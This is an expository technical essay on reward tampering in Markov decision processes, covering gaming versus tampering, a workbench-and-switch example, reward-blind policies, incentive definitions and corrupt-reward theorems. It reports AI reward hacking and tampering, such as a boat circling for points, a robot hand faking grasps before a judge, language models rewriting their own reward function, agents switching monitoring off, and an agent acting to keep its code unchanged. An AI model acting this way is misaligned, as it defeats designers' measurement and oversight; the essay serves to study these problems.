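# Reward tampering and optimal policies in Markov decision processes: when not tampering can be optimal, and what restricted comparisons and invariance constraints guarantee

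## Rewards, policies and optimality

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal called the reward. A designer chooses the reward so that doing a task increases it, such as points for winning a game or a positive number each time a cleaning robot puts a mug in the sink. Reward tampering occurs when the agent increases the reward by interfering with the process that produces it. For example, a robot that could rewrite the program that scores it could get the reward without moving the mug.

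An agent that maximises reward and is able to tamper with it will not necessarily do so, because tampering may take time and may yield only slightly more reward than the task does. To determine whether the agent will tamper in a given case, we need to specify exactly what it maximises and over what period. The standard way to do this is with a Markov decision process.

### Markov decision processes

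A Markov decision process describes an agent that acts in discrete steps. It consists of:

- a set $S$ of states the world can be in;
- a set $A$ of actions open to the agent;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $r(s, a)$, the number the agent receives for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

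At step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives $r(s_t, a_t)$, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities given by $P$. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, treats this as a requirement that the state contain everything about the past that affects the future. If it matters now whether somebody unlocked a door an hour ago, the state has to record that.

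The chapter's example is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. Searching brings in more cans than waiting but drains the battery, so the best action on a low battery depends on later rewards as well as the next one.

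A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the agent can be in. Written $\pi(a \mid s)$, it covers the case where the situation is simply the current state. To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and in the discounted setting this is the return

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. With $\gamma$ below 1 the sum stays finite even though it never ends, as long as the rewards are bounded. A constant reward of 1 per step, for instance, adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The discount factor also measures patience. A reward twenty steps away keeps about 12 per cent of its weight at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 82 per cent at $\gamma = 0.99$.

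The value $V^\pi(s)$ of a state is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$, whatever $\pi$ recommends there, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. A simple relation ties the two together:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it is likely to lead.

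### What makes a policy optimal

Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest value that any policy achieves from state $s$. A policy is optimal if it achieves $V^*(s)$ in every state. These best values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big\}.$$

The expression in braces is $Q^*(s,a)$, the value of taking $a$ now and acting as well as possible from then on. So the equation means that an agent does best from a state by taking the action with the highest $Q^*$ there.

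The rest of the subject relies on the theorem that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, full observation of the state, and $\gamma < 1$ has an optimal policy that is deterministic (it never randomises) and stationary (it depends only on the current state). The survey *Reinforcement Learning* credits the result to Bellman's work of 1957. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a modern proof based on the following idea. The right-hand side of the Bellman equation maps any guess at the values to a new guess. For any two guesses, the largest gap between the outputs is at most $\gamma$ times the largest gap between the inputs. Applying the map repeatedly therefore makes all guesses converge to the same solution, $V^*$. A policy that always takes the same maximising action in a given state is deterministic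 and stationary, and its value is $V^*$ in every state.

A policy can depend on the whole history of the interaction, but in these processes that brings no advantage. It can help in a partially observed process, where the agent cannot see the state and receives only observations that carry some information about it. In Belomestny and colleagues' formulation, the policy then conditions on the sequence of observations so far. For example, an agent that cannot see whether a sensor is broken may have good reason to remember its earlier readings.

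Two details of the definition matter for tampering. First, there can be more than one optimal policy, because when two actions tie for the highest $Q^*$, the agent may take either or randomize between them. So "some optimal policy never tampers" is a weaker claim than "no optimal policy tampers". Second, an optimal policy must achieve the best value in *every* state, including states it would never reach. A policy that gets the highest possible return from the start state may still choose a suboptimal action in a state it never reaches, in which case it is optimal from the start state but not in the full sense.

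### Where the reward comes from

In the textbook account, reward comes from outside the agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. The chapter always places the computation of reward there, even if the agent knows exactly how its rewards are produced, because this computation defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily".

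An agent can influence many things that it cannot change at will, so the word "arbitrarily" leaves open whether it can influence the reward function. The mathematical definition rules this out by making $r$ a fixed table with one entry for each state and action. Actions move the world from state to state, and so determine which entry the agent collects next, but they never change the entries themselves.

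In practice, a program typically computes the reward from data supplied by cameras or other sensors, and people often contribute by rating the agent's behaviour or correcting the program. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use the term reward process for the implemented reward function, the machinery that supplies its inputs, and any channel through which a user updates it, taken together. The reward process is part of the world, so if the agent acts in that same world, as a robot in a building or a program with network access does, some of its actions may affect the reward process, regardless of what the textbook boundary stipulates.

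We therefore need two notions of reward. The observed reward is the number the agent receives and learns or plans to maximise. The intended reward is the number the designer would assign if the reward process worked as meant. Everitt and colleagues write both with one function $R$ and a parameter $\theta$ that determines which reward function is in force. At time $t$ the observed reward is $R(s_t; \theta_t)$ and the intended reward is $R(s_t; \theta_*)$, where $\theta_t$ is the current setting and $\theta_*$ is the one the designer wanted. The two rewards agree as long as $\theta_t$ and $\theta_*$ assign the same numbers to the states that occur. They can also differ when $\theta$ does not change, if the function receives false information about the state.

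### Gaming and tampering

Reward hacking is the broad term for getting high observed reward without the intended result. It can happen for largely unrelated reasons, which the literature has not always distinguished. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides it into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward.

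In the best-known case of gaming, retold in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), researchers in 2016 trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the in-game score as its reward. They had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. But the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the targets reappear after a while. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It never finished the race, yet its score was on average 20 per cent higher than that of human players. The scoring machinery worked correctly and awarded every point according to the game's rules. The error was treating those rules as a description of good racing.

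Some versions of the video game Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game through a particular sequence of moves. Everitt and colleagues point out that a capable agent could in principle use it to set the score directly. This would be tampering, because the agent would bypass the rules for awarding points rather than exploit a flaw in them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* concedes that examples of this type are somewhat contrived. Since then, there has been at least one case with a trained system. According to the evidence review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), language models that researchers had trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward function without being trained to do so. The rate was below one per cent, and the review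 notes that such a training sequence may not arise naturally.

Reward gaming and reward tampering need different fixes. To prevent gaming, the designer can try to write or learn a more accurate reward function. A more accurate function doesn't help if the agent can overwrite it or forge its inputs, so to prevent tampering, the designer has to protect the software, the hardware and the people who give feedback.

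Some cases are hard to classify as either gaming or tampering. Dharna and colleagues also describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp objects while a person watched on a screen and judged its attempts. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. One could call this gaming if one thinks the judge rewarded the wrong thing. But if the reward process includes the judge's view of the scene, the hand was corrupting an input to that process, and tampering seems the better word. The answer depends on what one counts as part of the reward process and what the designer took for granted about it. A bare Markov decision process specifies neither, so formal models of tampering have to add this information.

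### An agent, a job and a switch

An agent at a workbench illustrates the trade-off. A meter measures its output and sets its observed reward, which is 0.8 for each step of honest work. A switch that jams the meter is five steps away, at the end of a corridor. If the agent walks there, it receives no reward for those five steps and presses the switch at the end of the fifth. From then on, the meter reads 1 at every step, whatever the agent does.

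The Markov decision process has six states: the workbench, four positions along the corridor, and a state for "the agent has pressed the switch", which the agent cannot leave. At the bench, the agent can work or set off down the corridor. In the corridor, it can walk on or turn back, and it gets no reward for either. After pressing the switch, it can idle or return to work, but one state covers both because the observed reward is 1 either way. Every move succeeds, and the agent knows which state it is in and how the meter and the switch work. The discount factor $\gamma$ is not fixed.

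The intended reward is 0.8 for a step of honest work and 0 for anything else, whether or not the switch has been pressed.

| What the agent is doing | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Working, before any press | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Walking the corridor, including the step that ends in the press | 0 | 0 |
| Working, after the press | 1 | 0.8 |
| Anything else, after the press | 1 | 0 |

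An agent that works throughout receives 0.8 at every step from step 0. An agent that sets off for the switch at once receives 0 at steps 0 to 4, and 1 at every step from step 5. Pressing the switch is tampering in the strict sense, because the meter belongs to the reward process and pressing the switch breaks the meter's link with the work. An intact meter gives exactly the reward the designer intended, so there is nothing to game. Compared with working throughout, tampering gives the agent 0.8 less per step for the first five steps and 0.2 more per step after that.

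A never-tampering policy presses the switch with probability zero. Can such a policy be optimal here? If so, is that specific to these numbers, or are there general conditions under which an agent that maximizes only observed reward does not tamper with the reward process?

Designers can compare or optimise policies within a restricted set, for example by keeping the agent close to behaviour they already trust. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) cites a formal result that one cannot prevent reward hacking without restricting the set of possible policies or controlling the optimisation. If the set contains no policy that enters the corridor, honest work wins the comparison within it, but this does not by itself establish that honest work is optimal for an agent that can enter the corridor.

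Designers can also impose an invariance constraint, which requires one thing to stay the same when another changes. The classic case is a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that a designer can add bonuses of a certain form to the reward to speed up learning without changing which policy is optimal. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) relies on this result to ensure that its own bonuses do not create a new gap between the reward and the task. But such bonuses preserve the policy that is optimal for the observed reward, and in the example that policy may include walking down the corridor. What would a constraint have to hold fixed, and under which changes, to guarantee anything about the switch?

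## Two meanings of access: reading the reward and influencing it

A policy that "never accesses the reward" may be one that never reads the reward, and so would act the same way whatever its value, or one that never influences the reward process, though it may read the reward. Neither property implies the other.

The workbench example covers all four combinations if we assume that the agent can make two different products and does not know which one gives the higher meter reading.

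| | Leaves the switch alone | Presses the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the meter | Makes the same product at every step | Walks five steps, presses the switch, then idles |
| Reads the meter | Tries both products and carries on with the one that earns more | Tries both products and, if neither earns 1, goes and presses the switch |

Policies that ignore the meter are reward-blind, meaning their actions do not depend on the reward signal or the reward parameter θ. Policies that leave the switch alone are never-tampering.

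An agent can influence its reward process without tampering with it. Everitt and colleagues describe a gridworld, a simulated world made of tiles, in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two reward parameters determine what a rock and a diamond are worth there. Visiting the user's tile sets the parameters to their intended values, while standing on a parameter's own tile flips that parameter between +1 and −1. Both actions influence the reward process, but only the second is tampering, because the designer meant the user to set the parameters.

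### When a policy can ignore the reward

Write $h_t$ for the states the agent has seen up to step $t$ and the actions it has taken before then. A policy ignores the reward signal if

$$\pi(a \mid h_t, r_0, \dots, r_{t-1}) = \pi(a \mid h_t)$$

for every sequence of past rewards. This is an invariance constraint on behaviour. If someone changes the numbers on the meter and nothing else, the probabilities of the agent's actions stay the same.

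An agent that cannot read its reward can still maximise it just as well if the reward function is fixed and known and the agent observes the state. The agent can then compute the reward at step $t$, $r(s_t, a_t)$, from the state and its action. If the reward also contains random noise, the agent can no longer predict the exact value, but the noise carries no information about later rewards that the agent could use. Bellman's theorem guarantees an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and such a policy does not use the reward signal.

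"Known" here means known to whoever or whatever works out the policy. The finished policy need not contain the reward function at all.

The claim is only that some optimal policy does not use the reward reading. Other optimal policies may still use it. For example, if two actions tie, an agent could choose between them according to the last digit on the meter and lose nothing.

An agent may even do best by not observing its reward. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) uses a monitored Markov decision process, in which a part of the world called the monitor determines whether the agent sees its reward. In one example, the agent receives a positive reward for moving to the rightmost cell, and it can press a button to turn monitoring on or off. While monitoring is on, the agent sees its rewards but incurs a penalty. The optimal policy is to go to the rightmost cell with monitoring off, so that the agent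 receives the reward without observing it.

### What ignoring the reward can cost

The argument fails if the reward function is unknown. Suppose an agent has two levers and ten pulls. One lever gives a reward of 1 per pull and the other gives 0. Each lever is equally likely to be the one that gives 1, and the rewards stay the same for all ten pulls.

Whether a blind policy sticks to one lever, alternates or chooses at random, each pull has probability ½ of hitting the paying lever, so the expected total over ten pulls is 5. A policy that reads the reward also has an even chance on the first pull, but afterwards the agent knows which lever pays. It stays with the first lever if that one paid and switches otherwise, so the remaining nine pulls all pay and the expected total is 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. An agent that knew the paying lever from the start would get 10, because it would not need the first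 pull to find out.

One reading is enough in this case, so the agent could ignore the reward from the second pull onwards. That changes if the reward function varies. Suppose a user requests either rocks or diamonds, chosen afresh with equal probability before each delivery. Delivering the requested good earns 1 and delivering the other earns 0. An agent that hears the request can always deliver the right good. An agent that ignores it earns half as much on average, and past experience does not improve its chances on the next delivery.

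The useful information here is the reward parameter, which the agent can read before it collects any reward. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a blog post on the work of Everitt and colleagues, calls this query access to the reward function. The agent receives a description of the function and can use it to evaluate plans.

Reading the reward can also help when the agent can't fully observe the state. Suppose the workbench agent's tool sometimes wears out without visible signs, and a worn tool produces nothing. The reward function is fixed and known, but a reading of 0 on the meter is the only evidence that the tool needs replacing. A blind policy would have to replace the tool on a schedule, sometimes too early and sometimes too late.

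### Rewards that the agent does not perceive

So far, reading the reward has mostly required no resources. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, considers agents that do not perceive their reward as they act but can estimate it at any moment by an experiment, which may require substantial resources. One example is Alice in Dominica, who donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She usually will not see the result when it occurs, and may never see it. Kosoy also has in mind AI systems that must ask humans about their reward and cannot do so constantly.

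Replacing the unseen reward with the agent's expectation of it, given what the agent has observed, leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged, so the best policy stays the same. But it hides how much the agent loses through ignorance. The usual measure of that loss is Bayesian regret, the expected difference between the agent's return and the return of a reference agent that knew the true environment from the beginning. After the replacement, the reference agent knows how its observations will unfold but has to compute its reward as if it did not know the true environment.

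Kosoy shows the difference with a problem that no agent can learn. It has three states: a starting state with reward ½, a bad state with reward 0 and a good state with reward 1. The agent has two actions, $a_+$ and $a_-$. According to one hypothesis, $a_+$ always leads to the good state and $a_-$ to the bad one. According to the other, it is the reverse. The agent receives the same observation at every step, whatever it does, so it can never learn which hypothesis is true. No action is irreversible, and the agent knows the reward of each state, but it can't tell which state it is in.

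If the hypotheses are equally likely, the expected reward is ½ at every step under any policy, and the return is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

The reference agent gets ½ in the starting state and 1 at every step after that, for a return of

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ these equal 5 and 9.5. The two-lever problem gives the same formulas if the pulls go on forever with discounting, but in that problem a policy that reads its reward attains the higher value. In Kosoy's problem only an agent with prior knowledge could attain it. The regret there is $\gamma/(2(1-\gamma))$, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In the two-lever problem, an agent that reads its reward loses at most half a point compared with one that knew the better lever from the start.

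Kosoy argues that the reward in this problem depends on a distinction that makes no observable difference. She therefore assigns rewards to what she calls instrumental states. An instrumental state consists of the probabilities of the observations that would follow from every possible course of action. Situations that yield the same probabilities are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. The reward function must also be continuous, and a probabilistic mixture of states must get the weighted average of their rewards.

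With this definition, Kosoy proves that the agent can always estimate its reward. For every such reward function, there is an experiment that ends with probability 1 and a bounded score for its outcome whose expected value equals the reward of the state in which the experiment *began*. The experiment may destroy that state. In Kosoy's example, Clippy is an agent that wants paperclips and pulls levers on the outside of a closed box to shape scrap metal inside it. Opening a shutter lets Clippy see the metal but makes the machinery in the box move chaotically and ruins the shape. Clippy can open the shutter occasionally to test a technique, but to have paperclips it must keep the shutter closed most of the time.

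In another of Kosoy's examples, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see the complete state, including the colour of every ball, but it doesn't know which metal is heavier. Once it learns this by experiment, it can sort them by colour.

For settings like this, where the agent observes the state and the experiments have a bounded expected length, Kosoy derives a limit on regret. With returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, there is a family of policies whose regret shrinks at least as fast as a constant times

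$$\sqrt[3]{(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}$$

as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The constant is larger if the experiments take longer or if the class of possible reward functions is more complex. In the unlearnable problem, by contrast, the regret on the same scale is $\gamma/2$ and never shrinks towards zero.

Kosoy's definition excludes rewards that the agent can never find out about. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) allows them and has the agent assume the worst. In its illustration, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, and the agent can never observe which. The agent should therefore go up, even if the treasure is there. This cautious rule cannot replace the missing information. In Kosoy's unlearnable problem, the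 worst case is 0 for both actions, so the rule would give no reason to prefer either.

This policy is hard to find by trial and error. Learning algorithms often encourage exploration by adding a bonus for actions whose reward is uncertain, and the bonus shrinks as the agent gathers data. If the agent can never observe the reward, the bonus never shrinks and the agent keeps trying forever. But an agent that assumes the worst from the start may give up on rewards that are merely difficult to observe. Kazemipour and colleagues combine the pessimistic estimate with a separate exploration routine that makes the agent try enough times before giving up. They prove that the method comes close to the best worst-case policy with a polynomial number of samples.

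Their model also assumes that the monitor is truthful, meaning that it shows either the true reward or nothing. This rules out a jammed meter that shows a false number. If a human supervisor leaves the room, for instance, the agent stops seeing rewards, but it must still maximise the rewards that the supervisor would have given. The agent can therefore influence whether it sees its reward without changing what the reward is.

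### Why blindness does not prevent tampering

The agent at the workbench can walk five steps, press the switch and then idle without ever looking at the meter. Once it has pressed the switch, it receives a reward of 1 per step whether or not it reads the meter. Every move succeeds in this example, so some fixed list of moves achieves the highest possible return from the bench. If tampering gives the highest return, a reward-blind policy that tampers is optimal from the bench.

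Requiring behaviour to be invariant to the reward channel guarantees that a false reading cannot change what the agent does. If a fault or an intruder raised the number on the display, a blind agent would carry on as before. But the constraint does not limit how the agent's actions affect the meter, so "work at every step" and "walk to the switch and press it" both satisfy it.

Being able to read the reward can still make tampering more efficient in some environments. If there were two switches and only one worked, an agent that could read the meter would know after pressing one whether to try the other. An agent that couldn't read it would have to press both or risk pressing only the broken one. The original example has a single switch that always works, so reading the meter gives no such advantage there.

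Making the reward imperceptible, as in Kosoy's setting, doesn't remove the problem either. There the reward of a state equals the expected score of an experiment begun in that state. Suppose the experiment is to look at the meter. If the agent presses the switch, it reaches a state in which the experiment would give a score of 1, so that state has a reward of 1 by definition, even if the agent never carries out the experiment. To remove the gain from pressing the switch, the designer would have to define the reward through an experiment that the switch does not affect, such as having somebody count the finished products by hand.

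A different problem arises when the agent learns what to do from a source it can influence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* cites an algorithm that nominally asks a user for a secret password but has an incentive to give the user the password, because the algorithm indirectly receives reward when the user enters it correctly. The paper calls a learning process uninfluenceable if the agent cannot manipulate it at all, in which case learning the reward function resembles ordinary Bayesian updating about a fact. The two-lever example fits this definition because pulling the left lever reveals whether it gives reward without changing whether it does.

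### Response incentives and control incentives

Reading corresponds to the formal concept of an incentive to respond, and influencing to that of an incentive to control. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) introduces both with a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. The decision affects attendance, which affects test results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. The lecturer also has an incentive to respond to the number of graduate students in the class, which is known in advance and bears on the best choice. The lecturer has no incentive to respond to whether students will fall ill, which would be useful to know but can't be found out in time, or to the reviews of the lecturer's latest paper, which are known but irrelevant.

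The definitions in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) apply to a single decision. A policy responds to a variable if, in some circumstances, setting the variable to a different value would change the decision. There is a response incentive on the variable if *every* optimal policy responds to it.

The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses a more elaborate hypothetical. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy, but one variable takes the value it would have had under some other decision, while the agent's actual decision keeps all its other effects. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on that variable if this change alters the expected utility for every optimal policy. The next section gives a graphical test for these incentives.

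In the two-lever problem, the decision is the second pull, and the agent observes the result of the first. Every optimal policy stays with the first lever if it paid and switches if it did not. If the other lever had been the paying one, the first result would have been different, and so would the decision. There is therefore a response incentive on the variable that determines which lever pays, but no control incentive, because no pull changes that variable.

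In the workbench example, by contrast, there is a control incentive on the meter's setting but no response incentive, if we treat the choice of a whole plan as one decision made at the bench. The agent already knows how everything works, so some optimal plan is a fixed list of moves and doesn't need to respond to the setting. The control incentive exists because, when pressing the switch is optimal, the agent's return would fall if the meter somehow remained intact.

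The agent still has an instrumental control incentive on the reward process even when its optimal policy is to work honestly and never tamper. If the agent stayed at the bench but the meter jammed at the moment when the agent could have pressed the switch, the agent would receive 1 per step from then on instead of 0.8. Tampering is worse than honest work only because the agent has to walk to the switch, and the definition leaves out the walk because it covers only the effect that passes through the meter.

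Under the definition of a response incentive, an agent may also respond to a variable that is withheld from it. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model receives the name of an applicant's high school but not the applicant's race. In the hypothetical population, race affects which school people attend, and the school affects their grades. Every optimal predictor then responds to race through the school, so the designers have to withhold the school as well to remove the incentive. Similarly, an agent that cannot see the meter may see the face of a supervisor who can. Its actions could then depend on θ even though it would satisfy the equation for ignoring the reward signal.

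Designers often want an agent to respond when people intervene. *Agent Incentives* mentions the shutdown button, where a response incentive is desirable because the system should stop when someone presses it. A response incentive is also desirable when a user corrects the reward function. Designers usually want the agent to read the correction but have no incentive to control it. A reward-blind agent at the workbench ignores every correction and may still press the switch.

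### The policy and the training algorithm

A reinforcement learning system can use reward in two places. The policy may receive it as an input when choosing an action, or the training algorithm may use it to select a policy. In many systems, only the training algorithm receives it. The policy in these systems is a neural network that maps observations to actions, and the algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to higher reward more likely. *Reward is not the optimization target* emphasises this role of reward in shaping the network.

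Removing the reward from the policy's input does not change the training algorithm, which still selects policies by their reward. Suppose an algorithm tries many blind policies at the workbench and keeps those with the highest return on the meter. If one of these policies walks to the switch and presses it, and gets a higher return than working would, the algorithm will favour it even though the agent has never observed a reward.

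The lever example shows how the two uses can substitute for each other. If the left lever gives the reward in every training run, the algorithm can settle on a blind policy of always pulling left, which earns 10 out of 10. If the rewarded lever changes at random between runs, no blind policy can average more than 5, and the algorithm must select a policy that reads the reward to do better. If the right lever gives the reward for the first time after training, the always-left policy earns nothing in ten pulls, while a policy that starts on the left and switches after a reward of 0 earns 9.

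The phrase "RL agent" can mean either a system trained by a reinforcement learning algorithm or a system that maximises reward. In the discussion under *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, a commenter suggested calling the first an "RL-trained agent" and the second a "reward-maximizer". An argument about what a reward-maximizer would do doesn't automatically apply to an RL-trained agent. However, the training algorithm may itself plan around the reward. A participant in the discussion of *towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization* points out that, at the extreme, the algorithm could be a large neural network that has its own model of the world and carefully picks which policies to try, rather than a simple procedure that adjusts the policy slightly after each trial. Such an algorithm reads the reward even if each policy it tries is blind to it.

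One can test whether a trained policy reads its reward. The post on inner alignment proposes training an agent that observes its reward from the previous step, altering that number at test time, and comparing the agent with others that never see their reward. If the agent pursues the altered reward, it has learned to follow the signal, whereas if it keeps pursuing the original reward, its behaviour does not depend on the number it is shown. Some language models do seem to respond to a displayed reward. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that a model exploited a hint when doing so would increase a field labelled "reward", but not when the field had a negative label such as "cost". An agent that ignores the altered number could still have learned in training to walk to a switch that changes its reward, so a test for tampering has to include such a switch.

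## How tampering is written into the model

The reward table of a standard Markov decision process is fixed, so researchers who study tampering have to add something to the process, and they have added different things. To compare these additions in one notation, we write $\hat r_t$ for the observed reward at step $t$ and $\dot r_t$ for the intended reward. In the standard process, the two are equal at every step by definition.

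### Rewriting observations

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, divided the agent's environment into two parts. An inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$. Before the agent receives it, the observation passes through a delusion box, which runs a program $d_t$ that the agent supplies as part of its action:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

At first the program leaves every observation unchanged. But the reward is one component of the observation, so the agent can supply a program that replaces the reward with 1, the maximum, and leaves the rest alone.

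An agent that maximises reward may not know whether the box exists. Suppose it gives this a probability $p$ and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ per step if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Trying to use the box brings at least $p$ per step in expectation, because the agent receives 1 whenever the box exists. Not using it brings at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, because even in a world without a box the reward can't exceed 1. Using the box is therefore better once

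$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that earns 0.8 per step by honest work would use the delusion box at the latest when it was about 83 per cent sure that the box existed. The box is available at every step, so the agent gives up no reward to reach it, while the agent at the workbench has to give up five steps of reward to reach its switch. Only doubt about whether the box exists keeps the agent from using it, so the model leaves out the trade-off that determines whether tampering is optimal in the workbench example.

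Ring and Orseau also consider agents that do not maximise a reward signal. One has a goal defined by its observations, and programs the box to show it the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal. Another tries to predict its observations, and makes the box output something predictable. Both cut themselves off from the inner environment, while the reward-maximiser only has to overwrite one number and still sees everything else. An agent that tries to learn as much as possible about its environment avoids constant use of the box, because the box hides the more complex world behind it. Ring and Orseau argue for these results informally and do not prove them as theorems.

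If we take the inner environment's reward as the intended one, the agent tampers in this model when it uses a program that changes the reward component. The model has no parameter θ, and the reward comes already computed with the observation, so we can't tell whether the agent changed the rule for computing the reward or forged the data the rule uses. Ring and Orseau also assume that the inner environment has no access to the agent's program, which rules out a supervisor who notices the program and reacts.

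In a second version, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code. Under special conditions, the best reward-maximiser then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged. While its code is intact, it can get a reward of 1 at every step from the box, so only losing its code can reduce its reward.

### False rewards in some states

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, place the fault in the reward itself. Their corrupt-reward process is a Markov decision process with a corruption function $C$ that takes the state and the intended reward and returns the observed reward:

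$$\hat r(s) = C_s(\dot r(s)).$$

In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, the corruption function $C_s$ returns 1 whatever the intended reward is, and elsewhere it returns the intended reward unchanged. The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, the intended reward function or the corruption function. It knows only that its world belongs to a certain class of possible worlds. A policy's regret in one of these worlds is how much less intended reward it gets than the best policy for that world.

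"Corruption" here is broader than tampering. The definition requires only that $\hat r$ and $\dot r$ differ in some state, whether because the rule is bad or because something interfered with it. The paper therefore also models the boat that circles in the lagoon as corrupt reward, because the score is high there and the intended reward is zero.

If the class of worlds contains every possible reward function and every possible corruption function, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum over all policies. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem.

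The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, the intended reward of each state is $1-\dot r(s)$, and the corruption function is $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$, which cancels the reversal. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so any policy behaves identically in both. Over $n$ steps, its two intended returns therefore add up to $n$. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest possible intended returns in the original world. A policy with return $G$ there has regret $M-G$. In the mirror world, the best possible return is $n-m$ and this policy gets $n-G$, so its regret is $G-m$. The two regrets add up to $M-m$, so at least one of them is at least $(M-m)/2$. Applying this to the world where $M-m$ is largest gives the theorem.

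At the workbench, the designer values a step of honest work at 0.8 and a step of idling beside the jammed meter at 0. In the mirror world, the designer values honest work at 0.2 and idling at 1, but the meter readings are the same. An agent that always works has no regret in the original world and a regret of $0.8n$ in the mirror world. These regrets are reversed for an agent that goes straight to the switch and then idles. Tossing a coin at the start to choose between the two plans gives a regret of $0.4n$ in each world, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret across the two worlds.

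Few designers would consider the mirror world plausible, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how corruption works. The theorem shows that designers cannot get this assumption from the meter's readings.

An agent that maximises observed reward can do badly even under mild assumptions. Everitt and colleagues assume that the number of corrupt states is limited, that the agent can reach any state from any other and stay there, and that many states have high intended reward. They construct a class of processes that meet these assumptions, with at most two corrupt states, in which an agent that maximises observed reward loses an average of $1-1/N$ per step in the long run, where $N$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. If $N = 10$, the loss is 0.9 per step.

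An agent that maximises its *expectation of the intended reward* loses just as much, even though it treats the readings only as evidence. After seeing the reading in every state, it settles on the state it considers best. The class contains another world with the same readings in which this state has the lowest intended reward and a state with the lowest reading has an intended reward of 1. The agent cannot distinguish the two worlds, so it makes the same choice in both. The result holds only if the agent's prior beliefs strictly favour one state, which nearly all priors do. It covers only a specially constructed class, so it doesn't mean that such agents fail in every process with a few corrupt states.

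### Feedback about other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the shower falsely gives a reward of 1, nothing the robot learns elsewhere contradicts this. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a process with decoupled feedback, in which the agent in state $s$ receives a reading, possibly blank, for a randomly chosen state $s'$, which may differ from $s$. Stories that describe good and bad outcomes and a supervisor's occasional careful evaluations of some situation are examples of such feedback.

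Suppose there are two states, rewards are 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt, meaning that any reading the agent receives there may be false. If the agent receives the same readings in both states, 0 for the first state and 1 for the second, they must be right, because a false reading would mean that both states were corrupt. An ordinary agent receives a reading only for the state it is in, so it would see 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. At most one of these readings could be false, so the intended rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1.

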